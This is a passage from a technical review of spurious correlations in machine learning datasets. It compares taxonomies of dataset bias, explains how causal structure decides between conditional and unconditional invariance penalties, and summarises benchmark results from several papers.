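| B, presentation disparity | Doctors X-ray patients earlier, when only 80 of the 200 with pneumonia show a shadow | 80 | 80 | 50% |
| B, annotation disparity | A program reads the diagnoses from reports and misses 50 of the 180 cases with a shadow | 130 | 130 | 50% |

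In every version, the same shadow is labelled pneumonia less often at hospital B, so a model can predict the labels better by recognising the hospital. The total numbers of recorded cases would differ, but a low total could equally result from fewer sick patients or more missed diagnoses. Developers could address the prevalence disparity by balancing the disease rates. The presentation disparity would require X-rays taken at the same stage of the disease, and for the annotation disparity someone would have to reread the reports.

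Jones and colleagues also ask whether the difference should persist when people use the model. If it should, ordinary training is likely to suit all three types. For example, breast cancer looks different in men and women because their breast tissue differs in density, and a model should learn this. The type affects the choice of remedy only when the difference is unwanted.

### What people mean by "spurious"

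Bell and Wang (2024), in *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning*, looked at how 287 papers justify calling a correlation spurious. In statistics, the word means that neither variable causes the other. Only 12 of the papers (4%) used a causal criterion. The others appealed to one or more of four ideas, or left the term undefined:

- 44% said that the correlation fails to generalise to new data.
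- 36% said that it is irrelevant to the task.
- 28% said that it causes harm.
- 18% said that a person wouldn't use it.

A correlation can be spurious in the statistical sense and still be useful. Bell and Wang point out that the brightness of the night could help predict the tides because the moon's phase affects both, although changing the brightness would not change the tides.

They apply the four ideas to the pneumonia networks of Zech and colleagues, who found that a network had learned to detect a metal token that technicians place on the patient. The token appears in the corner of the image, and its position varies between hospitals. All four ideas count against relying on the token, because it is irrelevant to the lungs, its meaning changes at a new hospital, a doctor wouldn't diagnose from it, and using it could hurt patients.

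Criteria for identifying shortcuts don't always agree. By the tests of generalisation and human-likeness, a chest drain might be an acceptable sign of a collapsed lung, since the correlation holds at many hospitals and a doctor could draw the same inference. Relying on it could still harm untreated patients, who have no drain. The generalisation test is also incomplete unless it specifies which data a correlation must generalise to. As Bell and Wang note, no correlation would qualify if it had to hold in every possible dataset.

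### How the types correspond

The table below places the types discussed so far in four of the schemes. None of the four has an entry for annotation artifacts or leakage, so those rows are inferred from the schemes' definitions, as are several other cells.

| Type | Steinmann and colleagues | Suresh and Guttag | Castro and colleagues | Jones and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selection bias | Sampling-induced | Representation bias | Sample selection | Possible cause of any disparity |
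| Capture bias | Sampling-induced | Representation or measurement bias | Acquisition shift | Presentation disparity, if groups differ |
| Label bias | Sampling-induced | Measurement bias | Annotation shift | Annotation disparity |
| Negative-set bias | Sampling-induced | Representation bias | Sample selection | No clear place |
| Confounding | World-induced | Historical bias, in some cases | Common cause of image and label | Prevalence disparity, in many cases |
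| Annotation artifact | Sampling-induced | No clear place | Manifestation shift, roughly | No clear place |
| Acquisition artifact | Sampling-induced | Measurement bias | Acquisition shift | Sign of the group, not a disparity |
| Leakage | Leaked features only | Evaluation bias, in part | No clear place | No clear place |

A column for Ye and colleagues would have "selection biases" in almost every row. Bell and Wang's four ideas don't correspond to rows, because a cue from any source can be irrelevant or harmful.

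These schemes describe negative-set bias least well. It can be counted as a kind of selection or representation bias, but this hides the fact that the missing pictures are ones without the object. Someone who hears that a boat dataset is unrepresentative may well photograph more boats instead of lakes without boats. Tommasi and colleagues relate both negative and label bias to class imbalance, but this doesn't fit the boat example either, because adding 100,000 street scenes to the negatives would greatly change the balance without adding any empty lakes.

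Annotation artifacts fit poorly into Castro and colleagues' scheme. SNLI's workers knew the label before they wrote the sentence, so the label caused the text. Outside the dataset, people contradict each other in other ways, so the same label goes with different text, which resembles a manifestation shift. But Castro and colleagues say that correcting a manifestation shift requires strong assumptions, whereas balancing or rewriting the sentences reduces the artifacts.

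A scheme for spurious correlations covers only some forms of leakage. It can include a leaked feature, such as a patient's ID number, which is a cue like any other, but it has no category for a duplicate in the test set, because a duplicate isn't a cue. Castro and colleagues mention leakage only in passing, when they warn that repeated use of a test set makes its scores unrealistic.

The last column treats acquisition artifacts differently because Jones and colleagues classify the possible reasons for an association with the label. Scanner noise or a hospital's token is only a trace of the scanner or hospital, and they count it among the features that reveal a patient's group.

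This is why the hospital token falls under several types at once. Its position is an acquisition shift. Pneumonia was far more common in the Mount Sinai data than in the NIH data, which is a prevalence shift, and Mount Sinai's looser labelling is an annotation shift. The respective remedies are covering the token, balancing the disease rates, and relabelling the data. Covering the token alone would probably achieve little, because networks can recognise a hospital from many other traces. Suresh and Guttag say that their categories aren't mutually exclusive, and any scheme used to choose remedies should probably allow one dataset to have several types.

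### Three meanings of "selection bias"

Selection bias appears in most of these schemes, and its meaning varies more than that of any other term. In the strict causal sense, which Castro and colleagues call the classic one, it arises when inclusion in the dataset depends on both the image and the label, or on causes of both. *Fairness Testing* (2022) defines it by a similar result, an unexpected correlation that sampling creates between a sensitive attribute and the outcome. The paper describes lie-detection datasets with such a strong sex bias that a simulated classifier using only this bias performed about as well as the best published detectors.

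Tommasi and colleagues use "sample selection bias" to mean that datasets differ in which inputs they contain, and say that it mainly corresponds to capture bias. For example, two datasets might contain different pictures of cars, but a given picture would get the same label in both.

The broadest meaning, which Suresh and Guttag call the traditional statistical sense, covers any gap between the training data and the true distribution. *Assessing Dataset Bias in Computer Vision* (2022) is nearly as broad, describing selection bias as a mismatch between a dataset and the environment in which a model will run.

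The same sampling choice can count as selection bias in some of the three senses but not in others. Suppose a collector keeps 90% of street scenes and 10% of nature scenes, regardless of what objects they contain. This is selection bias in the two looser senses but not in the strict one, because the choice doesn't depend on the label and so creates no new association between scene and object.

The remedies also differ. If only the mix of inputs has changed, it is enough to weight each picture by how much more common its kind is in the real world than in the dataset. In the factory where an inspector deleted most photographs that showed faulty parts and had no timestamp, the weights must depend on the label as well as the timestamp. Weights based on the timestamp alone would be the same for every remaining photograph without one, so the share of these showing faults would stay too low.

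### Can every type be reduced to selection?

Steinmann and colleagues argue that, broadly speaking, every spurious correlation that sampling induces comes from selection bias, by which they mean that the sampling process doesn't draw completely at random from the true distribution. If they are right, selection, capture, label and negative-set bias are all forms of selection bias in this sense.

Several cases from earlier sections seem to contradict the claim that selection explains all these correlations. Winkler and colleagues photographed the same 130 lesions with and without ink, so the two sets of pictures show the same lesions and differ only in how the skin looked. Stojnić and colleagues tied compression to object class by changing the image files, and they kept every ImageNet picture. The program that misses diagnoses at hospital B doesn't exclude any patient. Steinmann and colleagues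 themselves add that measurement errors can induce correlations, which is hard to reconcile with the claim.

The mathematics of selection makes the difficulty precise. If $S=1$ means that an example enters the dataset, then

$$P(x, y \mid S=1) = \frac{P(S=1 \mid x, y)}{P(S=1)}\, P(x, y).$$

Selection can make an example more or less common, but it can't produce one that had a probability of zero, because it only multiplies the original probability. For example, a careless labeller can mark an X-ray "healthy" when only a pneumonia patient could have it, but no way of choosing patients from a correctly labelled population will produce that pair.

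The best defence of the reduction is to choose a larger population that includes every possible version of each picture. For lesions, this means all the photographs that anyone could have taken of them, with and without ink. For ImageNet, it means each picture in all 22 compression settings. A dataset then contains one version of each picture and leaves out the rest, and a shortcut arises if the choice of version depends on the label. Gardner and colleagues' model of a biased writer treats annotation artifacts this way. The reduction follows almost directly from Suresh and Guttag's broad definition.

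Treating bias as selection from a larger population works for capture bias and reasonably well for annotation artifacts, but badly for wrong labels. Wrong labels can result from selection only if the population includes them as well as the right ones. A perfectly random sample would then contain errors, and the population would no longer be the ground truth.

Castro and colleagues take the opposite position and call sample selection a "fundamentally different process" from a shift between datasets. In selection, someone accepts or rejects members of one population, whereas in a shift, something outside the dataset, such as a new scanner, changes what data can be collected. Yet they also say that rejecting poor-quality images has much the same effect as an acquisition shift. For example, a training set might lack noisy scans because a technician discarded them or because the scanner never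 produced any. Adding artificial noise in training might help in both cases, but developers can recover real noisy scans only in the first.

The reduction is therefore defensible as a description of the resulting distributions, but less so as advice. It does raise the useful question of whether anyone can still get the excluded versions. A program can recompress a picture in seconds, but someone has to write the missing SNLI sentences from scratch.

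### Which schemes recommend remedies

The strongest claims about remedies come from the two causal schemes. Castro and colleagues match each shift to a correction or say that none is available without strong assumptions. Jones and colleagues give a three-step procedure: identify the disparity, decide whether it should persist, and choose the training method and measure of success. Veitch, Kaur and their colleagues go further by deriving constraints on training from the causal diagram. Other researchers base their categories on the shift that occurs when a model is deployed.

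Suresh and Guttag also want their categories to point to solutions, and their example of the two engineers shows that they sometimes do. Hovy and Prabhumoye suggest countermeasures for each of their five sources. The survey by Fabbrizzi and colleagues focuses more on finding and measuring bias. Steinmann and colleagues and Ye and colleagues both describe origins and remedies at length, but mostly as separate lists, so knowing where a shortcut came from doesn't help the reader choose a method. Bell and Wang describe judgments rather than sources, and their four ideas can help a team agree on what counts as a failure before choosing a remedy.

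The causal recommendations rest mainly on reasoning from diagrams, but Jones and colleagues also try to explain why, in one puzzling experiment, adversarial training made a classifier worse on CIFAR-S, a dataset in which some of the pictures were turned grey. They suggest that the dataset contains a hidden presentation disparity, which adversarial training can't correct, because removing the colour also changes how the objects look. They didn't test this possible explanation.

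## Causal type and the choice of training constraint

Developers can discourage a model from using a cue by adding one of two main kinds of penalty in training. An unconditional penalty compares examples that have the cue with examples that don't, and is zero only if the model's outputs have the same distribution in both groups. A conditional penalty makes this comparison separately for each label. If one of two hospitals marks its X-rays, the unconditional penalty pushes a model to give both hospitals' patients the same distribution of pneumonia scores. The conditional penalty pushes it to match the distributions among patients with pneumonia and, separately, among those without. Often only one of these penalties lets the model keep the feature that its designers want, and which one depends on why the cue is correlated with the label.

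### A common cause of cue and label

Suppose a model has to predict whether shoppers will mark a product review as helpful, an example adapted from *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations* (Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues, 2021). The designers want the model to use whether a review is detailed ($C$) and to ignore whether its tone is upbeat ($A$). Half of all reviews are detailed and, independently, half are about books ($U$), so there are four equally common kinds of review. Book reviewers are always upbeat and nobody else is, so $A = U$. Shoppers mark a review as helpful ($Y$) if it is detailed or about a book, so $Y = C$ or $U$.

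| Detailed ($C$) | About a book ($U$) | Upbeat ($A$) | Helpful ($Y$) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Half of the upbeat reviews are detailed, and so are half of the others, so a model that used only detail would have an unconditional penalty of zero. Among the helpful reviews, however, only half of the upbeat ones are detailed, while all of the others are. This is because a helpful review that isn't upbeat can't be about a book, so it must be detailed. The conditional penalty therefore discourages the model from using detail, which is the feature the designers want.

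The conditional penalty also allows the shortcut. The rule "detailed or upbeat" predicts the correct label for every review in the table, so among reviews with the same label its prediction doesn't vary with tone, and the conditional penalty is zero. The unconditional penalty would penalize this rule, because the rule predicts "helpful" for all the upbeat reviews but only half of the others.

### A cue caused by the label

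Now suppose a model must reproduce dermatologists' judgements of whether a skin lesion is suspicious ($Y$). The designers want it to use irregular borders ($C$), which half of the lesions have. The judgement agrees with the border 80% of the time. The dermatologists then place a ruler ($A$) beside 90% of the lesions they judged suspicious and 10% of the others before taking the picture.

Among suspicious lesions, 80% have an irregular border whether or not there is a ruler, so the conditional penalty allows a model to use the border. But 90% of the lesions with a ruler are suspicious, so the chance that a lesion with a ruler has an irregular border is

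$$0.9 \times 0.8 + 0.1 \times 0.2 = 0.74.$$

Without a ruler, it is 0.26. The unconditional penalty therefore counts against the border.

A model that uses only the border and the ruler can bring the unconditional penalty to zero only by ignoring the border or by using the ruler to compensate. For example, it could flag as suspicious every irregular lesion without a ruler, 68% of irregular lesions with one, 32% of regular lesions without one, and no others. It would then flag half of the lesions in each group. No such model can meet the constraint exactly and be right more than about 57% of the time. The penalty would also have made the model in this example depend on the ruler, which it was supposed to ignore, so adding a ruler would change many of its predictions.

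The table compares four rules. In the third column, the cue has reversed, so only the reviews of other products are upbeat, and the dermatologists place rulers beside 10% of suspicious lesions and 90% of the others.

| Rule | Accuracy in training | Accuracy if the cue reverses | Unconditional penalty | Conditional penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviews: detailed | 75% | 75% | Zero | Above zero |
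| Reviews: detailed or upbeat | 100% | 50% | Above zero | Zero |
| Lesions: irregular border | 80% | 80% | Above zero | Zero |
| Lesions: ruler | 90% | 10% | Above zero | Above zero |

### The general rule

Veitch and colleagues call a model counterfactually invariant to a cue if changing the cue would never change the prediction. If $X(a)$ is the input that would have occurred had the cue been $a$, then a model $f$ is invariant when $f(X(a)) = f(X(a'))$ for all $a$ and $a'$. This can't be checked directly on ordinary datasets, because they don't contain the same review in both an upbeat and a flat version. But Veitch and colleagues prove that every invariant model satisfies an independence condition that is testable on such datasets. In the table, $\perp$ means "is independent of".

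| Causal structure | Condition |
|---|---|
| The label causes the input | $f(X) \perp A \mid Y$ |
| The input causes the label, and cue and label have a common cause | $f(X) \perp A$ |
| The input causes the label, and selection links cue and label | $f(X) \perp A \mid Y$ |

The last row also requires the association to be "purely spurious", meaning that the parts of the input affected by the cue don't help predict the label once the cue and the rest of the input are known. To see why selection requires the conditional version, suppose tone is unrelated to detail or helpfulness, but a collector keeps reviews according to their tone and label. Among the helpful reviews, the decision depends only on tone, so it can change how many are upbeat but not what share of the upbeat ones are detailed.

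The first row matters for medical images because a disease usually causes the signs that a model should use. In the earlier example of two hospitals, 40% of patients at one and 10% at the other had the disease. Suppose the disease leaves a shadow on 90% of sick patients' scans, and 10% of healthy patients' scans also show one. The shadow then appears on 42% of scans at the first hospital and 18% at the second, so the unconditional penalty would discourage the model from using the shadow. Among sick patients, the share is 90% at both hospitals. The hospital's mark and the disease have a common cause, as tone and helpfulness do, but this case needs the conditional penalty because the label causes the intended feature.

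To turn the conditions into penalties, Veitch and colleagues use the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), a measure of distance between two distributions that is zero only if they are identical. For a cue and a label with two values each, the penalties are

$$\text{unconditional} = \text{MMD}\big(P(f(X) \mid A=0),\; P(f(X) \mid A=1)\big),$$

$$\text{conditional} = \sum_{y=0}^{1} \text{MMD}\big(P(f(X) \mid A=0, Y=y),\; P(f(X) \mid A=1, Y=y)\big).$$

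Training minimises the ordinary loss plus one of these penalties, weighted by $\lambda$. The training data must include the cue or a proxy for it. Adversarial training could enforce the same conditions.

Veitch and colleagues also prove that the invariant model that is most accurate on the training data can remain the most accurate invariant model when the association between cue and label changes. The overall share of each label has to stay the same, and with a common cause, the effects of the intended feature and the common cause on the label have to add up without interacting. The theorem doesn't cover the review example, where these effects interact because being about a book makes no difference to a review that is already detailed.

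Requiring invariance can also reduce accuracy on every dataset. Suppose a phrase appears in a film review only if the film is both good and a comedy. In any dataset, every review containing the phrase is then about a good film, but a model that is invariant to genre can't use the phrase, because changing the genre would remove it.

### Tests on product reviews

Veitch and colleagues tested the rule with BERT, a pretrained language model. In one experiment, the model had to predict the star ratings of clothing reviews. The researchers added one of two meaningless suffixes to common words such as "the", and resampled the reviews so that the suffix was associated with a high or low rating. The label causes the input here, because people write a review to explain their rating, so the conditional penalty should be the right one. When the researchers swapped the suffixes, 1.4% of predictions changed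 under the conditional penalty, compared with at least 2.8% under the unconditional one. A strong unconditional penalty also made the model less sensitive to the suffix, but much less accurate.

In a more natural experiment, the cue was a review's sentiment, approximated by its star rating. One model predicted whether readers found a review helpful, where the text causes the label. Another predicted whether the product was tagged as clothing, where the label causes the text. The researchers then swapped positive and negative adjectives in the reviews. In both tasks, the matching penalty made predictions less sensitive to the swap. In the clothing task, the unconditional penalty made the model more sensitive than ordinary training did, as it would in the lesion example.

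The matching penalty also gave the best results when the association changed. In training, the label matched the star rating in 30% of reviews. As this share rose in the test data, models trained without a penalty became much less accurate, and at 80% the model predicting helpfulness did worse than guessing. Models trained with the matching penalty lost less accuracy, though they were somewhat less accurate on data like the training set. For negation words in MultiNLI, too, only the conditional penalty improved worst-group accuracy.

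The researchers created the associations in the product reviews. For helpfulness, they made the number of votes that counted as "helpful" depend on the star rating. Strictly speaking, this makes the rating a direct cause of the label, so the two can be associated without a common cause. The unconditional penalty is still the right one as long as the intended feature is unrelated to the rating, but the experiment didn't really test a hidden common cause.

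### No single constraint suits every cue

Kaur, Kıcıman and Sharma (2022), in *Modeling the Data-Generating Process Is Necessary for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, extend the rule to datasets with several cues. They assume that the intended feature causes the label and sort cues into four types. The examples from Waterbirds and satellite images come from their paper.

| Type of cue | Example | Intended feature independent of cue | Intended feature independent of cue, given the label |
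|---|---|---|---|
| Independent of the label | Year of a satellite image | Yes | Yes |
| Caused by the label | Background in Waterbirds | No | Yes |
| Confounded with the label | Region of a satellite image | Yes | No |
| Linked to the label by selection | Background, if an editor rejects untypical pictures | No | Yes |

Neither column has a "yes" in every row, and Kaur and colleagues prove that no other independence condition on the feature, the cues and the label holds for all four types. They also prove that if a model violates a condition that the intended feature satisfies, the model's error will change under some shift in the association between cue and label. Any method that always applies the same constraint must therefore fail on some dataset. This could explain why comparisons of such methods have found no consistent winner.

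If the label causes the intended feature, the entries in the table change. The conditional constraint then holds for all four types, while the other constraint does not hold for cues linked to the label. A developer therefore needs to know how the label relates to both the intended feature and the cue.

Kaur and colleagues tested their method, which adapts the constraint to each cue, on handwritten digits sorted into two classes. The digits came from several environments, meaning groups of examples recorded under the same conditions. A digit's colour matched its label 90% and 80% of the time in the two training environments, but only 10% of the time in the test environment. The researchers had deliberately changed a quarter of the labels, so a model using only shape could score at most 75%. In a second version, each environment had its own rotation angle, and a third version combined colour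 and rotation. The table gives accuracy on the test environment.

| Method | Colour | Rotation | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 30.9% | 61.9% | 25.2% |
| Invariant risk minimisation (IRM) | 50.0% | 61.2% | 39.6% |
| Unconditional penalty on the environment | 29.7% | 62.2% | 24.1% |
| Conditional penalty on the environment | 29.4% | 62.3% | 32.2% |
| Adapted constraints | 70.4% | 62.4% | 54.1% |

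IRM looks for features for which the same predictor is best in every training environment. On the coloured digits, it did no better than guessing, while the adapted method came close to the maximum. But the adapted method had the colour of each digit and the others had only the environment, so its advantage doesn't come from the choice of constraint alone.

A better comparison uses small NORB, a set of photographs of toys in five categories. In the training data, lighting was strongly associated with category. Kaur and colleagues varied only the condition under which the features had to be independent of the lighting.

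| Features independent of lighting | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| No such constraint (ordinary training) | 65.5% |
| Unconditionally | 72.7% |
| Given the environment | 76.2% |
| Given the label | 79.7% |
| Given the label and the environment | 85.4% |

The label causes the cue here, so the constraint has to condition on the label. It also has to condition on the environment, because the environments contained different toys. On the coloured digits, where the environments had similar contents, also conditioning on the environment raised accuracy only from 69.7% to 70.4%.

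All the mismatched constraints beat ordinary training on small NORB, so a poor choice of constraint isn't always worse than none. It is riskier, though, because accuracy fell below 40% when the researchers increased the weight on the penalty that ignored the label, but stayed about the same when they increased the weight on the right constraint.

On Waterbirds, where the competing methods were also given the background labels, the adapted method had a worst-group accuracy of 84.5%, compared with 66.0% for ordinary training. An existing method that applied nominally the same conditional constraint reached 77.0%. Of two adversarial methods, the unconditional one reached 78.5% and the conditional one 69.9%, the opposite of what the theory predicts. How a method enforces a constraint can evidently matter as much as which constraint it enforces.

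Kaur and colleagues also tuned every method, including the strength of its penalty, on data distributed like the test set. This treats the methods alike, but a developer who doesn't yet know how the association will change couldn't tune this way. A developer with labelled data from the new setting could try both penalties and keep the one that worked, without knowing the cue's causal type.

### Cues that nobody recorded

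Researchers often know where each example came from but haven't recorded the cue. *The Causal Structure of Domain Invariant Supervised Representation Learning* (Wang and Veitch, 2022) discusses a model that screened photographs of the retina for diabetic eye disease at 11 clinics in Thailand. Room lighting, ageing cameras and inconsistent use of eye drops affected the pictures. If a dataset records only the clinic, a penalty has to use the clinic in place of the lighting.

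Wang and Veitch show that the right constraint again depends on the causal structure. The disease causes the signs in the photograph, so the model's features should be independent of the clinic given the diagnosis. In other structures, the features should be unconditionally independent of the environment, or the label should be independent of the environment given the features. Enforcing the wrong condition can make a model rely more on the unwanted cue.

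IRM relaxes the condition that the label be independent of the environment given the features. Its best-known demonstration uses coloured digits, but in that task the label causes the input, so a different condition is needed. Wang and Veitch found that IRM failed on a simpler version of the task when the share of each label differed between environments. Reweighting the labels so that their shares match can fix this failure, and many researchers do so routinely without realising that it changes the causal assumption.

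The same conditions appear in research on fairness, where the cue is a protected characteristic such as sex. Demographic parity requires predictions to be independent of sex, equalised odds requires this given the true outcome, and calibration requires the outcome to be independent of sex given the prediction. *Causal Context Connects Counterfactual Fairness to Robust Prediction and Group Fairness* (Anthis and Veitch, 2023) matches demographic parity to measurement error, equalised odds to selection on the label, and calibration to selection on the predictors. In each setting, if a model meets the matching criterion, changing someone's sex wouldn't change its prediction.

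### Independence doesn't guarantee invariance

Even the right penalty may leave a model dependent on the cue. Suppose half of all inputs have a cue and half, independently, have some other property. A model predicts 1 if an input has exactly one of the two, and 0 otherwise. It then predicts 1 for half of the inputs with the cue and half of those without, so its predictions are independent of the cue. But adding or removing the cue would change every prediction.

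Fawkes and Evans (2023), in *Results on Counterfactual Invariance*, prove that this problem is general. Their formula implies that if a model predicts 1 with the same probability $q$ whether or not the cue is present, the share of inputs whose prediction would survive a change of cue can be anywhere from $|1-2q|$ to 1. The minimum is 80% at $q = 0.9$, because few predictions are 0, and zero at $q = 0.5$. Independence alone doesn't determine $q$, so it doesn't guarantee any minimum level of invariance.

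They also show that when all the variables are discrete, invariant models almost always use only variables that the cue doesn't affect. So if the cue affects everything in the input, the only invariant model is usually one that gives the same answer every time. "Almost always" here means that the exceptions would have probability zero if one picked a causal model at random, though someone could still construct one.

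Veitch and colleagues acknowledged that their conditions were necessary but not sufficient, so a penalty of zero can't show that the model ignores the cue. Their experiments suggest that a penalty matched to the causal type reduces sensitivity to the cue, which they measured by editing the reviews and counting how many predictions changed. A developer who relies on a penalty should run the same test.

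### Can data reveal the causal type?

Researchers usually can't determine the causal type of a bias from the training data alone. Jones and colleagues argue that for any training dataset, one can construct opposing causal models that fit it equally well but require different remedies. Jones and Glocker repeat the argument and conclude that every method for reducing bias relies on causal assumptions.

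In the lesion example, the border agrees with the judgement 80% of the time, the ruler agrees with it 90% of the time, and the border and ruler are independent given the judgement. These proportions fit a model in which the border influences the judgement and the judgement determines whether a ruler is used. They fit equally well if the ruler influences the judgement and the judgement determines the border. Under the first model, there is reason to ignore the ruler; under the second, the border. We can reject the second model only because of what we already know about rulers.

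Recording the ruler as the unwanted cue identifies which property to ignore, but not how it became associated with the label. Researchers usually can't check whether the intended feature is independent of the cue overall or only given the label, because they can't measure that feature directly. It is hidden in pixels or words, and the model is trained to find it.

Kaur and colleagues describe special conditions under which data from several environments can reveal the type. Researchers have to record all the cues, every cue associated with the label has to be of the same type, and the intended feature must be equally common in every environment. They can then apply these tests in order:

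1. If the cue is independent of the label, it belongs to the independent type.
2. Otherwise, if the label is independent of the environment given the cue, selection links cue and label.
3. Otherwise, if the input is independent of the environment given the cue and the label, the label causes the cue.
4. Otherwise, the cue and the label have a common cause.

To see how the last two tests work, suppose a second clinic places rulers beside 80% of suspicious lesions and 20% of the others. At both clinics, 80% of the suspicious lesions with a ruler have an irregular border, so the label causes the cue. Suppose also that on a second website, tone matches the type of product only 80% of the time. Among helpful, upbeat reviews, 50% are detailed on the first site and 56% on the second, which indicates a common cause.

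The tests depend on demanding conditions. If one hospital sees more women than another, for example, the intended features may differ between hospitals, and Kaur and colleagues say that somebody then has to supply the type of any cue associated with the label. The tests also assume that selection works the same way in every environment. In Kaur and colleagues' artificial selection data, the selection rule varied between environments, so the tests would wrongly indicate that the label causes the cue. That mistake would be harmless because both types need the conditional penalty, but mistaking either type for a common cause would lead to the wrong penalty.

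Other kinds of data may be more informative. *Detecting and Identifying Selection Structure in Sequential Data* (2024) proves that observations of a sequence can be used to distinguish selection from hidden common causes, again under conditions on the causal structure.

Behnam and Wang (2026), in *Structure-agnostic Causal Representation Learning*, try to automate the choice. Their method measures how badly a model's features violate each of the three conditions that Wang and Veitch discuss, and gradually concentrates the penalty on the least violated condition. They reason that a model can satisfy the right condition without losing much accuracy, whereas a wrong one forces it to discard useful information. The method requires environments that differ in enough ways. With 5,000 artificial examples, it identified the structure correctly at least 95% of the time.

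On coloured digits, Behnam and Wang's method chose the right structure in 92% of runs. Its accuracy on the test environment was 45.2%, compared with 27.2% for ordinary training and 10.3% for a method that always applied the matching constraint. A rule based only on colour would have scored 10%, so applying the right constraint did nothing to remove the shortcut. Even 45.2% is below the 50% expected from guessing, and Behnam and Wang also tuned the penalty on test data. On PACS, a collection of photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches, statistical tests rejected all three conditions for every training set, so the method could only pick the closest one.

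Data augmentation can avoid the problem. Developers generate versions of each input that differ only in the effects of the cue, and train the model to treat them alike. Wang and Veitch prove that if the versions cover every possible effect of the cue, this produces the most accurate invariant model, whatever the causal structure. Varying the brightness of retinal photographs might come close to covering the effects of room lighting. Rewriting a review in every possible tone without changing its content is much harder, and changing a bird's colour can also change which species it appears to be.

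## How far the type predicts the remedy in experiments

Kaur and colleagues proved that no single training constraint suits every type of cue, but a theorem can't show how much a poor choice reduces accuracy in practice. Several large experiments have compared remedies across kinds of bias, some grouping datasets by what changes when the model is used and others by causal type.

### New cue values and changed correlations

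*OoD-Bench* (Ye, Li and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes two ways test data can differ from training data. In a diversity shift, the test data contain cue values that never occurred in training, such as sketches when all the training pictures were photographs. In a correlation shift, the cue values did occur in training but go with different labels in the test data. An acquisition artifact can cause either. Using a new scanner causes a diversity shift, while sending the sickest patients to a different one of the scanners used in training causes a correlation shift.

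For a cue $z$ with separate values, let $p$ be the distribution of the training data and $q$ that of the test data. The size of each shift is

$$D_{\text{div}} = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_{z \text{ in only one}} |p(z) - q(z)|,$$

$$D_{\text{cor}} = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_{z \text{ in both}} \sqrt{p(z)\,q(z)}\, \sum_y |p(y \mid z) - q(y \mid z)|.$$

Suppose half of all bird pictures show water and half show land, and the background matches the bird in 95% of training pictures but only 50% of test pictures. Then $D_{\text{div}}$ is 0 and $D_{\text{cor}}$ is 0.45. If every test picture shows a desert instead, $D_{\text{div}}$ is 1 and $D_{\text{cor}}$ is 0.

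Real cues are hidden in pixels, so the researchers trained a network to tell training examples from test examples and estimated both quantities from its features. The method requires labelled test data, which a hospital that hasn't yet installed a model may not have.

The experiments compared ordinary training with 15 other methods on four datasets with mostly diversity shift and three with mostly correlation shift. On each dataset, a method scored +1 if its accuracy was higher than ordinary training's by more than the standard error, -1 if it was lower by more than that, and 0 otherwise. The table shows every method with a positive total on at least one group of datasets.

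| Method | Diversity shift, score | Diversity shift, mean accuracy | Correlation shift, score | Correlation shift, mean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0 | 70.5% | 0 | 63.1% |
| RSC | +2 | 71.1% | -1 | 61.4% |
| MMD | +2 | 69.7% | -1 | 68.5% |
| SagNet | +1 | 70.4% | -2 | 62.0% |
| VREx | -1 | 70.0% | +1 | 71.7% |
| Group DRO | -1 | 68.9% | +1 | 63.7% |

No method scored positively on both kinds of shift, and the researchers recommend investigating the kind of shift before designing a method. The mean accuracies support this less clearly. MMD, which makes features look alike across environments, scored +2 on diversity shift despite a lower mean accuracy than ordinary training, because it was slightly better on three datasets and 4.3 points worse on the fourth. On correlation shift, it scored -1 despite a higher mean than ordinary training, because it gained 20.8 points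 on coloured digits and lost a little on the other two datasets.

VREx, which penalises differences in error between environments, also has a high mean because of the coloured digits. It reached 56.3% on them, compared with 29.9% for ordinary training, but was within a point of ordinary training on the two datasets of real photographs. On one of those, the best method was RSC, which had otherwise done well on diversity shift. The evidence for matching the method to a correlation shift therefore comes mostly from one artificial dataset.

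*Rethinking GA2Ms* (2026) still calls the distinction particularly useful, but a much larger comparison suggests otherwise. In *An Analysis of Model Robustness across Concurrent Distribution Shifts*, Jeon, Choi and colleagues (2025) trained more than 100,000 models using 26 methods and 168 pairings of training and test data. Some pairings combined an unseen environment with a spurious correlation. Models that generalised better under one shift tended to do so under others, and simple augmentation worked best overall.

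The choice of methods may explain the disagreement. *OoD-Bench* mainly compared training objectives and used the same small network for every dataset except the digits. Jeon and colleagues also included augmentation and large pretrained models, which can improve recognition in general.

### Spurious correlations and three kinds of imbalance

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Change is Hard*, use a finer division. They split an input into the intended features $x_{\text{core}}$ and other attributes $a$, such as the background, and rewrite the probability of a label as

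$$P(y \mid x) = \frac{P(x_{\text{core}} \mid y)}{P(x_{\text{core}})} \cdot \frac{P(a \mid y, x_{\text{core}})}{P(a \mid x_{\text{core}})} \cdot P(y).$$

The three factors are the evidence from the intended features, the evidence from the attributes, and how common the label is. Spurious correlation distorts the evidence from the attributes, and so does attribute imbalance, where some attribute values are much rarer in training than others. Class imbalance distorts the factor for how common the label is. The fourth type covers attributes that are missing from training but occur in testing.

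"Change is Hard: A Closer Look at Subpopulation Shift" reports results from more than 10,000 models, trained with 20 methods on 12 datasets of images, text and medical records. One experiment divided each network into the layers that extract features and the final classifier, and balanced the training data for one part at a time. The table shows the change in worst-group accuracy, in percentage points, compared with ordinary training.

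| Main type of shift | Balanced data for the features | Balanced data for the classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Spurious correlation | -0.3 | +8.1 |
| Attribute imbalance | +1.1 | 0.0 |
| Class imbalance | -0.2 | +11.9 |
| Unseen attributes | -0.4 | -0.4 |

The type seems to predict the remedy here, since retraining the classifier helped with two types and not with the others. But the gain for spurious correlations may have another cause. In the main comparison, the methods weren't given each example's attribute, so balancing meant making the labels equally common. That can't break the link between birds and backgrounds in Waterbirds, where 95% of each kind of bird would still be on its usual background.

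Four of the datasets have a spurious correlation, and three of these also have class imbalance. One method that retrains the classifier on balanced labels gained 7 to 12 points on those three, but only 1.0 on MetaShift, a set of cat and dog pictures without class imbalance. Much of the apparent success against spurious correlations could therefore come from correcting class imbalance.

### The same images with different causal types

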